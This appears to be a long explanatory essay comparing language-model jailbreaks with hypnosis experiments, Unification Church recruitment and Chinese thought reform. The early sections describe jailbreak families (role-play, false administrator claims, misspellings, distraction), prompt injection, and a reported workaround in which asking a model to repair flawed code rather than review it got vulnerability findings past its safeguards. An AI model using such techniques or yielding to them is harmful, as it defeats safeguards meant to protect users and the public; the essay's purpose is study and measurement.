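# Hypnosis, Coercive Persuasion and Confidence Tricks Compared with Jailbreaks of Language Models

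## What a jailbreak is and what would count as a human counterpart

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks consist of ordinary text, such as a story with a part for the model to play, a long run of examples, or a false claim of authority. Hypnosis, cult recruitment, police interrogation and fraud can also lead people to do or believe things they would ordinarily reject. Researchers who study jailbreaks often borrow words from these human cases and write of tricking, persuading or manipulating a model. The borrowed words may describe a weakness that models share with people, or only how an attack looks to a human reader. Deciding which is right takes some knowledge of how a model comes to refuse requests.

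### How a model becomes an assistant

A language model is a neural network, a program with many layers of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, during training the network processes very large amounts of data, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

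In the first phase, pre-training, the network receives the beginning of a news article, a book or a forum thread and learns to predict what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that this demands a lot. Continuing a worked multiplication correctly takes arithmetic, and continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job takes some model of what each of them wants and knows. A network that has finished pre-training can therefore write in the voice of many characters, or personas, including swindlers as well as doctors.

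Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant. A crude way is to give it a few sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully (one early experiment used fourteen) and let it continue the pattern. For a finished product, they also adjust the weights again, using dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues describe this second phase, post-training, as refining one persona, the Assistant, out of all those the network can produce. They say they do not know how complete this description is. If it is roughly right, the other personas are still available after training, and role-play attacks try to bring one of them out.

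Refusal training is the part of post-training in which a model learns to decline certain requests. Like the rest of post-training, it works by example. Developers reward refusals of requests they consider dangerous, and the network has to generalise to requests that nobody thought of. Many companies also add a separate layer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model from answering when a request or an answer looks dangerous. The distinction matters for a comparison with people because refusal training shapes what the model itself does, whereas a classifier is more like a guard posted beside it, and getting past a guard reveals little about the person being guarded.

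A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A user who cannot retrain the model can influence it only through its context, which is all the text it reads before it answers, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Models can pick up a pattern from examples in the context without any change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, makes them useful, but attackers also exploit it.

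### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

Published definitions of a jailbreak vary. Anthropic counts any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including classifiers. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) defines it as prompting that manipulates a model into departing from its intended goal of being both helpful and safe. A narrower definition, getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, suits the human comparison best because it concerns the model's own behaviour.

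Giarrusso and colleagues also show that jailbreaks include very different kinds of technique. They had 48 master's students in Rome attack a small Italian-English model, collected 1,364 conversations, and sorted the techniques into seven families. Some look social, such as impersonation and fiction, persuasion, and pretending to have administrator privileges. Others do not, such as overloading the model with distracting tasks, or disguising a request with misspellings and codes so that it no longer resembles anything in the safety training. Misspelling the name of a restricted drug, by comparison, is unlikely to get a pharmacist to hand it over.

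A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if it came from someone entitled to instruct it. The user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. For example, an assistant may read a web page or email on the user's behalf that contains an instruction planted by a stranger. The resulting action, such as forwarding a file, may be one the model is free to take when its user wants it, so the failure lies in misjudging who gave the instruction. Developers have made progress against both. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time, and the 2026 edition found that harmful outputs had become harder to elicit, though users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

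Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does the forbidden thing. This rate means little unless we also know how often the same request succeeds when made plainly, with no attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the attack success rate with the survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients are alive three years after a new treatment, a doctor still needs to know how many survive on the standard one. In one large evaluation that the paper re-examines, plain requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. This was partly because many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

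The success rate also depends on the number of tries. If a request has a probability *p* of succeeding once, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A request that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this effect with Llama 2, an old model from Meta. They sent it the same plain requests 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random, and counted a request as successful if any answer complied. By that measure, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best elaborate jailbreak in the original evaluation had scored 88%, though a different judge decided what counted as success, so an attacker could apparently have done nearly as well by repeating the plain requests.

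The judge is often another language model, and it will miss some successful jailbreaks and flag some harmless answers. If *α* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the measured rate will average *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks succeed exactly half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. Because *t* and *f* differ between the two systems, the measured rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other.

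A control condition makes it easier to tell how much persuasion changes a model's behaviour. In a 2026 study by researchers at Wharton and elsewhere, summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, models complied with 35.3% of objectionable requests in the control condition and 51.3% when the request included a persuasion technique. Persuasion therefore raised compliance by 16 percentage points, a much smaller effect than the 51.3% alone would suggest.

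### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Jailbreaks matter more as models get better at tasks such as breaking into computer systems, and in June 2026 one led the US government to force two commercial models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's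 *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step to date to restrict access to advanced AI. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

Accounts of the episode conflict. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) referred to a jailbreak of Mythos, while Anthropic's account concerns Fable. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that presidential adviser David Sacks publicly said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal.

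The more interesting dispute for the comparison with people is whether the Amazon technique was a jailbreak at all. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn 2026) describes her findings. The model refused to review a piece of flawed code for security problems, but it repaired the code when the researchers asked for that instead. Repairing a flaw requires finding it, so the answer could help an attacker as well as a defender. Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because repairing code is the most valuable thing a model can do for defensive security. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an actual exploit. Administration officials made a far graver claim to Fox Business, that the workaround gave access to the full hacking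 abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder account, but it named the models it had compared, while Fox Business did not name the officials. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that the classifier would interrupt more harmless programming work.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall, however reliably it works. At the other end of the scale are universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. As of June 30, nobody had found one for Fable 5.

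### Three things that can happen to a person

Human cases need the same careful sorting, because the same act can have different causes. Suppose a bookkeeper pays a forged invoice after a call from someone who sounds like the managing director. She has been deceived about the facts, but her judgement of right and wrong is intact, and she would have refused had she known who was calling. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means getting access, money or obedience by deceiving people instead of attacking machines.

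Now suppose her manager threatens to dismiss her unless she signs a statement she knows is false, and she signs. This is compliance, which means doing what someone asks without coming to believe in it. She has all the facts and still disagrees, and she will probably say so once the threat is gone.

Internalisation changes what a person believes. A man joins a closed community, loses touch with his old friends, hears one doctrine every day for months, and comes to believe it, though he would once have laughed at it. Psychologists call this coercive persuasion when a group causes it by controlling someone's surroundings, company and information over time. He will defend the doctrine even when nobody is watching, which the bookkeeper would never do for her false statement.

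Real cases mix these. A recruiter may lie to get someone to join, and a person who complies for long enough may begin to believe. To tell them apart, an investigator has to look beyond the act to what the person says in private, or does after learning the truth or escaping the pressure.

It is unclear how terms like "belief" and "value" apply to a language model. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs or values to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. An experimenter can use a simpler behavioral test. If a model reliably refuses a plain request but carries it out under attack, it has departed from its own standard, whatever that standard amounts to inside the network.

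### Four questions and two answers

Four questions make it possible to set a police interrogation beside a long prompt.

- What does the target do, and does it count as wrong by the target's own lights? A locksmith who mends a lock has abandoned no principle, even if a burglar learns something by watching. Moussouris's objection to the Amazon finding has the same form.
- What share of targets give way, compared with a control group? Some people will do odd things for a stranger who simply asks, and some models will answer a supposedly forbidden question the first time.
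- How much time and pressure does it take? For people the measure may be minutes on the telephone or weeks in a camp. For models it may be the number of attempts, the length of the context or the cost. The research organisation FAR.AI used cost when it tested four leading models in July 2026: according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.
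- Does the change last, or does the target disown it? A suspect may retract a confession the next morning, and a convert may stay for decades. A jailbreak leaves the weights untouched, so for a model the question is mostly about what happens later in the same conversation.

There are two rival answers to the larger question. One is that models learned human habits of response from human writing, so a jailbreak exploits an extreme form of the weakness that persuaders, interrogators and swindlers exploit in people. The other is that a jailbreak exploits gaps in what training taught the model to refuse. On this view, it is a different kind of failure and resembles human persuasion only because the attacks are written in human language.

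## Hypnosis: the acid and snake experiments

Hypnosis has a reputation for overriding the will, which would make it the most direct human counterpart to a jailbreak. A hypnotist usually starts with an induction, a routine of relaxation and focused attention, and then gives suggestions. A suggestion invites someone to experience or do something that seems to happen by itself, such as an arm rising or a name slipping from memory. Wagstaff (2008), in *Hypnosis and the Law*, cites research from several countries in which the public pictures a hypnotised person as being in a trance, under the hypnotist's control and barely aware of what is going on. Most researchers now reject that picture, but for decades its defenders could point to experiments in which hypnotised people reached for venomous snakes and threw acid at an assistant.

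### Rowland, Young and the replication in Sydney

In 1939 the psychologist L. W. Rowland asked two deeply hypnotised people to pick up a live rattlesnake from a box, telling them it was a coil of rope. One reached for it at once and touched a pane of invisible glass. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to go on. Two more people reached for the snake even though Rowland did not disguise it, and two threw sulphuric acid at an assistant's face after hearing how dangerous the acid was. Rowland also invited 42 people who were not hypnotised to pick up the snake, and all but one refused to go near the box. P. C. Young reported similar results in 1952. Seven of his eight hypnotised participants handled snakes and threw nitric acid, but recoiled from these acts when awake.

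Rowland and Young both concluded that hypnosis had produced the behaviour. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, objected that the two men had pressed their hypnotised participants hard to comply but had not pressed the others in the same way. In 1960, at the University of Sydney, Orne and Evans repeated Young's procedure as exactly as they could and added the missing comparison groups.

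Each participant sat in front of a box with a window and began with easy tasks, taking out a coin, a piece of chalk, a lizard and a harmless green snake. An assistant in thick gloves then put in a red-bellied black snake, one of the most venomous in Australia, and a sheet of glass slid silently across the window. The hypnotist asked the participant to pick the snake up. Next, the participant watched concentrated nitric acid eat into a copper coin for about a minute. The hypnotist asked the participant to take the coin out with a bare hand and then put that hand straight into a basin of soapy water. Afterwards, the experimenters secretly swapped the real acid for a harmless coloured liquid, told the participant that he was furious with the assistant, and asked him to throw the "acid" in the assistant's face.

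| Group | What the experimenter's manner conveyed | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised (6) | He expected them to comply | Five did everything; the sixth became upset at the lizard and went no further |
| Simulating hypnosis (6) | The same | All six attempted everything |
| Awake, told they were a control group (6) | As nearly as possible the same | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of these five refused the snake |
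| Awake, treated like Rowland's comparison group (6) | He expected them to refuse | Three reached for the snake; one attempted both acid tasks |
| The five compliant hypnotised participants, awake the next day | He did not necessarily expect them to comply | Most refused; two tried the snake and threw the acid, and another took out the coin |

If Orne and Evans had run only the first group and the last two, they would have confirmed the earlier conclusion, because hypnotised people did dangerous things and most people who were awake would not. Including the second and third groups removed most of that difference. Orne and Evans also showed the tasks to members of their own faculty, who were not taking part in an experiment, and could not persuade any of them to do even the coin task.

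With six people in each group, small differences between groups mean little, and Orne and Evans did not test them statistically. They argued that their main point did not depend on numbers, because if unhypnotised people will do these things at all under the same treatment, the acts cannot prove hypnotic compulsion.

### How the simulator control works

The second group in the table is the important one, and researchers kept using its design after the experiment. Evans screened students for their response to hypnosis, then chose six who readily entered deep hypnosis and six who had shown no response in at least two long attempts. He told the unresponsive six to try to fool an experienced hypnotist by pretending to be deeply hypnotised. Each watched one good hypnotic subject under hypnosis, but Evans did not coach them or tell them what the hypnotist would ask for.

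Orne then took all twelve through the tasks without knowing which were pretending, and found out only after each session. An experimenter who knows may press one group a little harder, or sound more confident, without noticing. Because Orne did not know, any pressure or hints he gave should have reached both groups alike.

The simulators also obeyed the instructions involving the snake and the acid, so the instructions and the setting were enough to produce the acts without hypnosis. If the simulators had refused, hypnosis would have been the obvious explanation for the hypnotised participants' obedience. The hypnotised participants may not have been pretending, as the simulators were. They reported feeling more passive under hypnosis and less concerned about the consequences than they were the next day. They may have obeyed for partly different reasons, but their obedience alone is not evidence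 of compulsion.

Simulators might go further than ordinary volunteers would, because they are trying to please one experimenter by deceiving another. Orne and Evans ran the third group in the table to check this. Those participants had nobody to deceive, and they did nearly as much. The assistant noticed that simulators hesitated more over the snake but threw the liquid more violently, while hypnotised participants sometimes failed to splash him at all. He knew who was hypnotised, however, so his impressions are weaker evidence than the counts.

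### Why participants felt safe

In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone who had attempted the tasks said they had felt quite safe. They found the tasks unpleasant and sometimes upsetting, but were convinced that responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. Nobody reported suspecting the glass. Some supposed that the experimenters had removed the snake's fangs or venom. Some doubted that the liquid was really acid, even as they put a hand into it. Others thought the assistant would duck, and one took him for an illusion made with mirrors.

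The participants were right about the precautions, which they had inferred from the request itself. *Antisocial behavior and hypnosis* (Orne, 1962) explains the reasoning with an imaginary capsule. Suppose an experimenter tells a volunteer that a capsule is poisonous but insists that the volunteer swallow it. No responsible experimenter would poison a volunteer, so the volunteer must conclude that the capsule is harmless or that an antidote is at hand. The more firmly the experimenter insists, the safer the volunteer can assume the act is. Asking whether someone would be willing to swallow poison gives no such assurance, so the sensible answer is no. Rowland had insisted with the people he hypnotised, but had mostly just asked his comparison group whether they would be willing.

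Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants infer what an experiment is meant to show and what is expected of them. Orne (1973), in *Communication by the total experimental situation*, gives examples of how strong these cues can be. When he asked casual acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they asked why, but those who had agreed to take part in a psychological experiment asked where to do them. A student of his offered people fried grasshoppers, and many refused. When the student called it an experiment, brought out a stopwatch and told people to eat as many as they could in thirty seconds, practically all of them started eating.

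On this account, participants also did not act against their own standards. Throwing acid at a stranger is a serious crime, but a participant who believes the assistant is protected has not agreed to hurt anyone. The snake and acid experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether hypnosis can make people do what they think is wrong.

### Can an experiment settle the question?

Orne and Evans wrote that their results do not show whether hypnosis can induce antisocial acts. They added that laboratory experiments may never settle the question, because participants trust the experimenter. Participants know that an ethical experimenter cannot arrange a real crime.

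The dispute also included positions that no result could disprove. Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, describes two. The psychologist W. R. Wells held that anyone who refused a command had not been hypnotized deeply enough, or had a hypnotist with poor technique. The psychiatrist Milton Erickson held that anyone who obeyed must already have wanted to do the act. Orne's own test was whether a hypnotist could get a person to do something under hypnosis that the same hypnotist, with the same relationship and urging, could not get them to do without it.

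Experimenters in the 1960s and 1970s tested a wider range of acts. Heap (2025), in *Hypnosis and Will*, lists stealing, dealing in heroin, making slanderous statements, mutilating a Bible and cutting up the national flag. Many hypnotised participants complied, but people asked to pretend to be hypnotised were equally likely to comply. Heap does not think these experiments were very good, perhaps partly because of ethical constraints. The participants had also still volunteered for research.

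The Bible and flag tasks have an advantage over the acid task because no hidden safeguard, such as a pane of glass, can make cutting up a Bible acceptable to someone who thinks it wrong in itself. A quarter of the participants, hypnotised people and simulators combined, refused one task or the other. A task that some people refuse is a better test, because hypnosis can't raise the rate of obedience if everybody already obeys. The experimenters nevertheless drew no conclusion about the power of hypnosis from this result.

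A smaller experiment came closer to the moral question by first establishing participants' moral views. Of 24 students who responded well to hypnosis, twelve were morally opposed to calling someone a certain crude name and twelve were not. The experimenters divided the students between hypnosis and a waking condition, and later suggested that they use the name on a stranger, who was actually a confederate. Six of the twelve who were not opposed did so, compared with one of the twelve who were. The sample is too small to provide strong evidence, but the results suggest that people's own standards mattered more than hypnosis did.

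Outside the ordinary laboratory, the evidence comes from single cases. Orne thought the most compelling was one the psychologist Milton Kline reported in 1958. A lawyer who had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law exposed himself in what looked like a public place. The authorities had helped keep the public away, presumably without his knowledge. Only some hypnotists could get him to do it, and the one who succeeded by direct suggestion already had a relationship with him. Nobody tested whether that hypnotist could have persuaded him without hypnosis.

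The criminal cases have the same gap. In one that the psychiatrist Paul Reiter described in 1958, a man robbed a bank after receiving a posthypnotic suggestion, which is meant to take effect after hypnosis ends. The robber was delusional and had a long, intense relationship with the hypnotist. The court convicted the hypnotist as an accomplice but declined to rule on whether hypnosis had caused the robbery. Orne reviewed such cases and found none without a close relationship that could by itself explain the crime.

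### Who responds to hypnosis, and whether they are more obedient

People differ widely in how strongly they respond to hypnotic suggestions. Researchers call this responsiveness hypnotisability and measure it with standard scales, such as the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, which is given to one person at a time, and the Harvard Group Scale. After an induction, the tester gives a fixed series of suggestions and counts how many the person responds to. *Hypnosis, motivation and compliance* (Orne, 1966) sorts these suggestions into four kinds. The first suggests a movement, for instance that the person is falling backwards. The second challenges the person to do something the tester has said is impossible, such as opening their eyes. The third suggests a hallucination or a lapse of memory, and the fourth is a posthypnotic suggestion.

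The scale is meant to measure an experience, but the tester usually scores only the person's behavior. Nearly everyone would fall backwards if simply told to, so falling is a sign of hypnosis only to the extent that the person falls because he feels himself drawn backwards. Someone who falls to be polite gets the same score, which is a weakness of the scales.

A few people respond to almost no hypnotic suggestions, a few respond to nearly all of them, and most fall in between. McCue (1985), however, notes in *The Nature of Hypnosis* that the distribution often has two peaks. Children between 8 and 12 respond more readily than adults. Training can raise scores somewhat, but responsiveness is fairly stable. When researchers retested 85 people after eight to ten years, the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.6, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. A later follow-up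 of Stanford students over 25 years found a correlation of about 0.7.

Orne did not find that people who score high on these scales were more obliging towards the hypnotist in general, although this might be expected if hypnosis worked by making people obedient. His laboratory gave people a stack of postcards and asked them, while they were awake, to post one back each day. The number they sent was essentially unrelated to how hypnotisable they were. Highly hypnotisable people tended to arrive late for their sessions, while unresponsive people tended to arrive early. When volunteers chose the strongest electric shock they would tolerate, the unresponsive ones chose higher levels.

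Those requests were made outside hypnosis, so they cannot rule out a change that lasts only during hypnosis. To test for such a change, Perry London and Marcia Fuhrer told both very responsive and very unresponsive people that they were good hypnotic subjects, gave everyone the same mild induction, and set them a physical task. The unresponsive people did at least as well as the responsive ones. Evans and Orne repeated the work in detail and found no difference between the groups. None of these tasks was immoral, but together the results count against the idea that hypnosis produces a general readiness to obey.

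### Why a suggested act feels involuntary

However, hypnosis does seem to change people's experience in a way that pretending does not fully reproduce. In *Suggested deafness during hypnosis and simulation of hypnosis*, researchers had the same people listen for target tones under several conditions, including hypnosis with a suggestion that they could hardly hear, and pretending to be hypnotised. The researchers promised money to the three best pretenders. In the ordinary condition, participants caught more than 90% of the targets. They caught far fewer both under hypnosis and when pretending, but they rated the tones as quieter only under hypnosis. Their electrical brain response to the targets was also weaker under hypnosis than when pretending.

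Wagstaff describes a long-running disagreement about how this happens. Some researchers regard hypnosis as a special altered state, while others explain it by ordinary processes such as imagination, expectation and role-playing. Both sides accept that people's experience changes. Three more specific accounts try to explain why a suggested act feels involuntary.

Dissociated control theory, which Kenneth Bowers and Erik Woody developed in the early 1990s, holds that the brain controls action at two levels. Routine actions run almost automatically, while a higher system plans, monitors and intervenes when something goes wrong. According to the theory, hypnosis weakens the higher system's control over routine actions, so a suggestion can trigger them directly. The arm then seems to rise by itself because the person has not deliberately raised it. Of the three accounts, this one leaves the most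 room for obedience, because the system that might block a suggested action is partly disengaged.

Cold control theory, which Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed in 2007, holds that hypnosis changes people's awareness of their own intentions. Raising an arm on purpose takes an intention to raise it, and knowing that one is doing it on purpose takes a further thought about that intention. According to the theory, a hypnotised person intends to raise the arm and does so, but mistakenly thinks "I am not doing this". If only this awareness changes, hypnosis should not enable people to do anything they could not do deliberately. Wagstaff reports that suitably motivated people who are not hypnotised can match hypnotised ones on feats of strength, endurance and pain tolerance. Hypnotised people's reasons for refusing an act should also still affect what they do, because the act still requires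 an intention.

Dienes, Peter Lush and their colleagues have since extended this idea beyond hypnosis. They use the term phenomenological control for the ability to change one's own experience, without noticing, to fit what a situation seems to call for. Demand characteristics could then alter what participants feel as well as what they report. Much of the recent argument concerns the rubber hand illusion, in which people watch someone stroke a fake hand in time with their own hidden hand and begin to feel that the fake one is theirs. Lush and colleagues found that people who respond strongly to suggestion also report a stronger illusion. In 2022 critics replied that responsive people also gave higher ratings when the strokes were out of time, so suggestibility did not explain the effect of the timing. Lush answered that people expect different things from the two kinds of stroking, so comparing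 them does not remove the influence of expectation, and the exchange did not settle the question.

These theories matter for coercion because they differ on how much of a person's judgement remains during hypnosis. Heap concluded in 2025 that modern theory gives little reason to regard extreme obedience as a property of hypnosis, even in very hypnotisable people, although some dissociative models might allow for it. Evidence also suggests that hypnotised people keep track of more than they are aware of. *Hypnosis*, an overview on Heap's website, reports that words people have "forgotten" at a hypnotist's suggestion still interfere with their recall of other words.

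The most plausible route to a hypnotic crime is deception. A hypnotist might persuade someone that a loaded pistol is a cigarette lighter, and the person would then do harm without any change in his morals. Orne doubted that such deception is ever complete, since hypnotised people will walk around a chair that they say they cannot see. He retells the French psychologist Pierre Janet's story of a deeply hypnotised woman at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. In front of magistrates, she stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with powdered sugar. After the visitors left, the students suggested that she was alone and should undress, and she woke up at once.

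Orne did think hypnosis could play a small part in bad behaviour. He compared it to a drink or two, which may loosen people up mainly by giving them an excuse. If both people believe the hypnotist is in charge, he may ask for things he would not otherwise dare to, and the subject may feel less responsible for doing them. Orne thought pressure from friends was likely to be more effective. The evidence supports real changes in what hypnotised people perceive and remember, and in whether they feel an action is their own. No one has shown that hypnosis itself makes people more willing to do what they think is wrong, but researchers have not been able to run an experiment that would rule it out.

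## Cult recruitment: the Unification Church workshops

The hypnosis experimenters tried to change what someone did for an hour or so, but a religious recruiter may hope to change what a person believes and how they live for years. In the 1970s many parents in Britain and the United States feared that the Unification Church, a new religion that Sun Myung Moon had founded in Korea, could do this to young adults against their will. Outsiders called its members Moonies, a name members now find insulting, and called its methods brainwashing.

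The church recruited people through residential workshops lasting from a weekend to several weeks. The British sociologist Eileen Barker and the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter counted how many guests went on to join, so this is one of the few cases of alleged brainwashing with a known success rate. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, recalls that her research began when she was invited to speak at a London conference and the invitation turned out to be from the church.

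### A guest's first weeks in California

One of the most detailed accounts of a guest's experience comes from the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988). David Molko was 27, had just qualified as a lawyer and was unsure what to do next. The court told his story as he and his fellow plaintiff had presented it, because no trial had yet tested the facts. For the sake of argument, the church conceded that its members had knowingly hidden its identity.

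On January 21, 1979, two men approached Molko at a bus stop in San Francisco and invited him to dinner with their "international community". He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. At dinner, members kept him apart from the other guests and talked to him constantly. After a lecture and a slide show about a farm called Boonville, they urged him to visit it that night and promised to provide whatever he needed. He signed a form and was in a van fifteen minutes later.

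The days at Boonville were tightly scheduled with exercise, lectures, group discussions, personal testimonials and singing. A member went with Molko everywhere, even to the bathroom. On Tuesday he asked again whether the group was religious, and a member again said no. When he said he wanted to go back to San Francisco, the men who had recruited him told him he was free to leave on a bus at three in the morning, but pressed him to stay for the important information still to come. On Wednesday and Thursday, the lecturers repeated the previous two days' lectures word for word. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court to Hear Appeal of Suit Accusing Moon’s Church of Fraud*, Molko also said members praised him when he responded well to the teachings and ostracised him when he did not.

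The group spent the weekend at a second site, Camp K, and then returned to Boonville for another week. By this time Molko felt disoriented and despaired about his future. On the twelfth day he asked again, and a member told him that the group belonged to the Unification Church. He was told that members had hidden this because people who knew bad stories about the church would not listen. He was angry and confused, but he agreed to stay and spent five to seven weeks in advanced training. When his parents flew in from Florida, he saw them for only a few hours and always with church members present. By then, members had taught him that his parents were agents of Satan. That spring he gave the church $6,000 and formally joined.

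Molko's fellow plaintiff, 19-year-old Tracy Leal, asked a camp director on her second day at Boonville whether the group were Moonies. He said they were not. She learned the truth 22 days after her recruitment, and she also stayed.

Some of these pressures also occur in ordinary life. A newcomer surrounded by people who agree with one another feels pressure to conform, and someone who has agreed to a small request, such as coming to dinner, may find it harder to refuse a larger one. The New York Review of Books describes another Boonville recruit, Chris, who signed up for an extra week and then pledged three more. He felt he had found the warmth and acceptance that college had lacked.

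There is little sign of physical hardship. Molko testified that the food was satisfying, and his testimony suggests he slept several hours a night. The sociologist Thomas Robbins quotes a psychiatric study in which members reported no overt coercion or physical deprivation at the workshops, although guests often did not know at first that the church ran them. A dissenting judge in Molko's case (which also appears as *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*) pointed out that by his second day at Boonville, Molko had felt drawn to the group because of the brotherly love he found there.

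### How many guests stayed

Barker collected her British data in 1978 and 1979. British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of surveys, lists her samples as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them in the London area. Her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) reports what became of more than 1,000 people who went to a workshop in 1979. The British workshops also involved constant company and flattery. The Spectator (1984) compared the methods to a salesman's and repeated Barker's story that someone in Liverpool had told her she had a beautiful nose.

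Galanter published a similar count in 1980. The American Psychological Association (APA), with Barker and other scholars, gave both sets of figures in a 1987 court brief supporting the church in Molko's case.

| Stage | Barker's guests | Galanter's guests |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop | 100% | 100% |
| Joined for more than a week | Under 10% | Under 9% |
| Still members after a year | No figure in the brief | Under 6% |
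| Still members after two years | Under 4% | No figure in the brief |

Of every 1,000 people who attended a workshop in Barker's study, somewhat fewer than 100 joined. More than half of those who joined had left two years later, leaving fewer than 40 members. The guests had already accepted an invitation to a religious or idealistic weekend, so a random group of Londoners would probably have joined at a lower rate.

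Even so, four per cent may be a high rate. Defenders of the brainwashing theory compare it with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1% of the audience came forward to declare their faith. Those people then went home to their ordinary jobs, while the church's long-term recruits gave up much more.

Barker's figures also come from London, whereas Molko and Leal joined in California. Galanter estimated from conversations with members that deception had brought in about half of new American recruits in the early 1970s, and he described recruitment around San Francisco as generally surreptitious. Boonville was reputed to be more systematic and effective than other centres, so its recruitment rate may have been higher.

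### Prisoners in China and Korea

The idea that such methods could override a person's will came from the Korean War. Some American prisoners seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs, and Edward Hunter, a journalist who also worked for the CIA, popularised the word "brainwashing" to explain this. In *Brainwashing*, the psychologist Edgar Schein traces the word to the Chinese *hsi nao* and argues that it best fits "thought reform", the Chinese Communists' programme of political indoctrination.

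Two books published in 1961 gave the idea a scholarly basis. One, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, draws on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's interviews in Hong Kong with people who had been through thought reform, including Westerners released from Chinese prisons. Lifton grouped the Westerners by their responses as obviously confused, apparent converts or apparent resisters. "Apparent" was a sensible qualifier, because what people say soon after leaving prison may not show what they will believe a year later.

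Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, studied American civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned. (This Barker is Curtis Barker, not Eileen.) Schein explained their experience in three steps, which he adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin:

1. Unfreezing. The captors undermine the prisoner's confidence in his beliefs and in himself. They cut him off from friends, humiliate him and insist that he is guilty, until he badly wants relief.
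2. Changing. The prisoner finds relief by adopting the outlook of the people around him, often cellmates who have already reformed. He starts to describe his own past in their terms, so that an ordinary job, for instance, becomes a crime against the people.
3. Refreezing. The people around him approve of the new outlook, and it settles into his everyday thinking. If he goes home to people who reject it, it may fade.

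The California court summarised the theory as first amplifying a person's anxieties and then offering a way to satisfy them. Molko's account fits that description fairly well, although he was already anxious about his future when he reached San Francisco.

Schein found that many captured soldiers collaborated in small ways to avoid punishment or gain comforts, but that few were really converted, and in 1958 he called the Chinese programme a failure considering the effort that went into it. Of about 3,500 American prisoners of war in Chinese camps, only about 25 refused to go home. Most of the collaboration was therefore compliance without internalisation. A reviewer in a CIA journal similarly wrote of thought reform in general that prisoners could hardly avoid producing some sort of confession, but that researchers still disagreed about how far they came to accept what they confessed.

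The small number of converts is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the Chinese army largely gave up on converting the Americans after mid-1951. In *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, Qu describes how the officers in charge expected to find fellow proletarians and instead found many Americans rallying around the Ku Klux Klan to resist indoctrination.

### The argument over free choice

In *The process of brainwashing*, the psychologist Margaret Singer places cults in the same tradition as the Korean and Chinese programmes. In Molko's case, she and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson argued that recruiters had controlled his social surroundings so thoroughly that he could no longer use his own will and judgement. If they were right, knowing the church's name could no longer help him when he learned it on the twelfth day.

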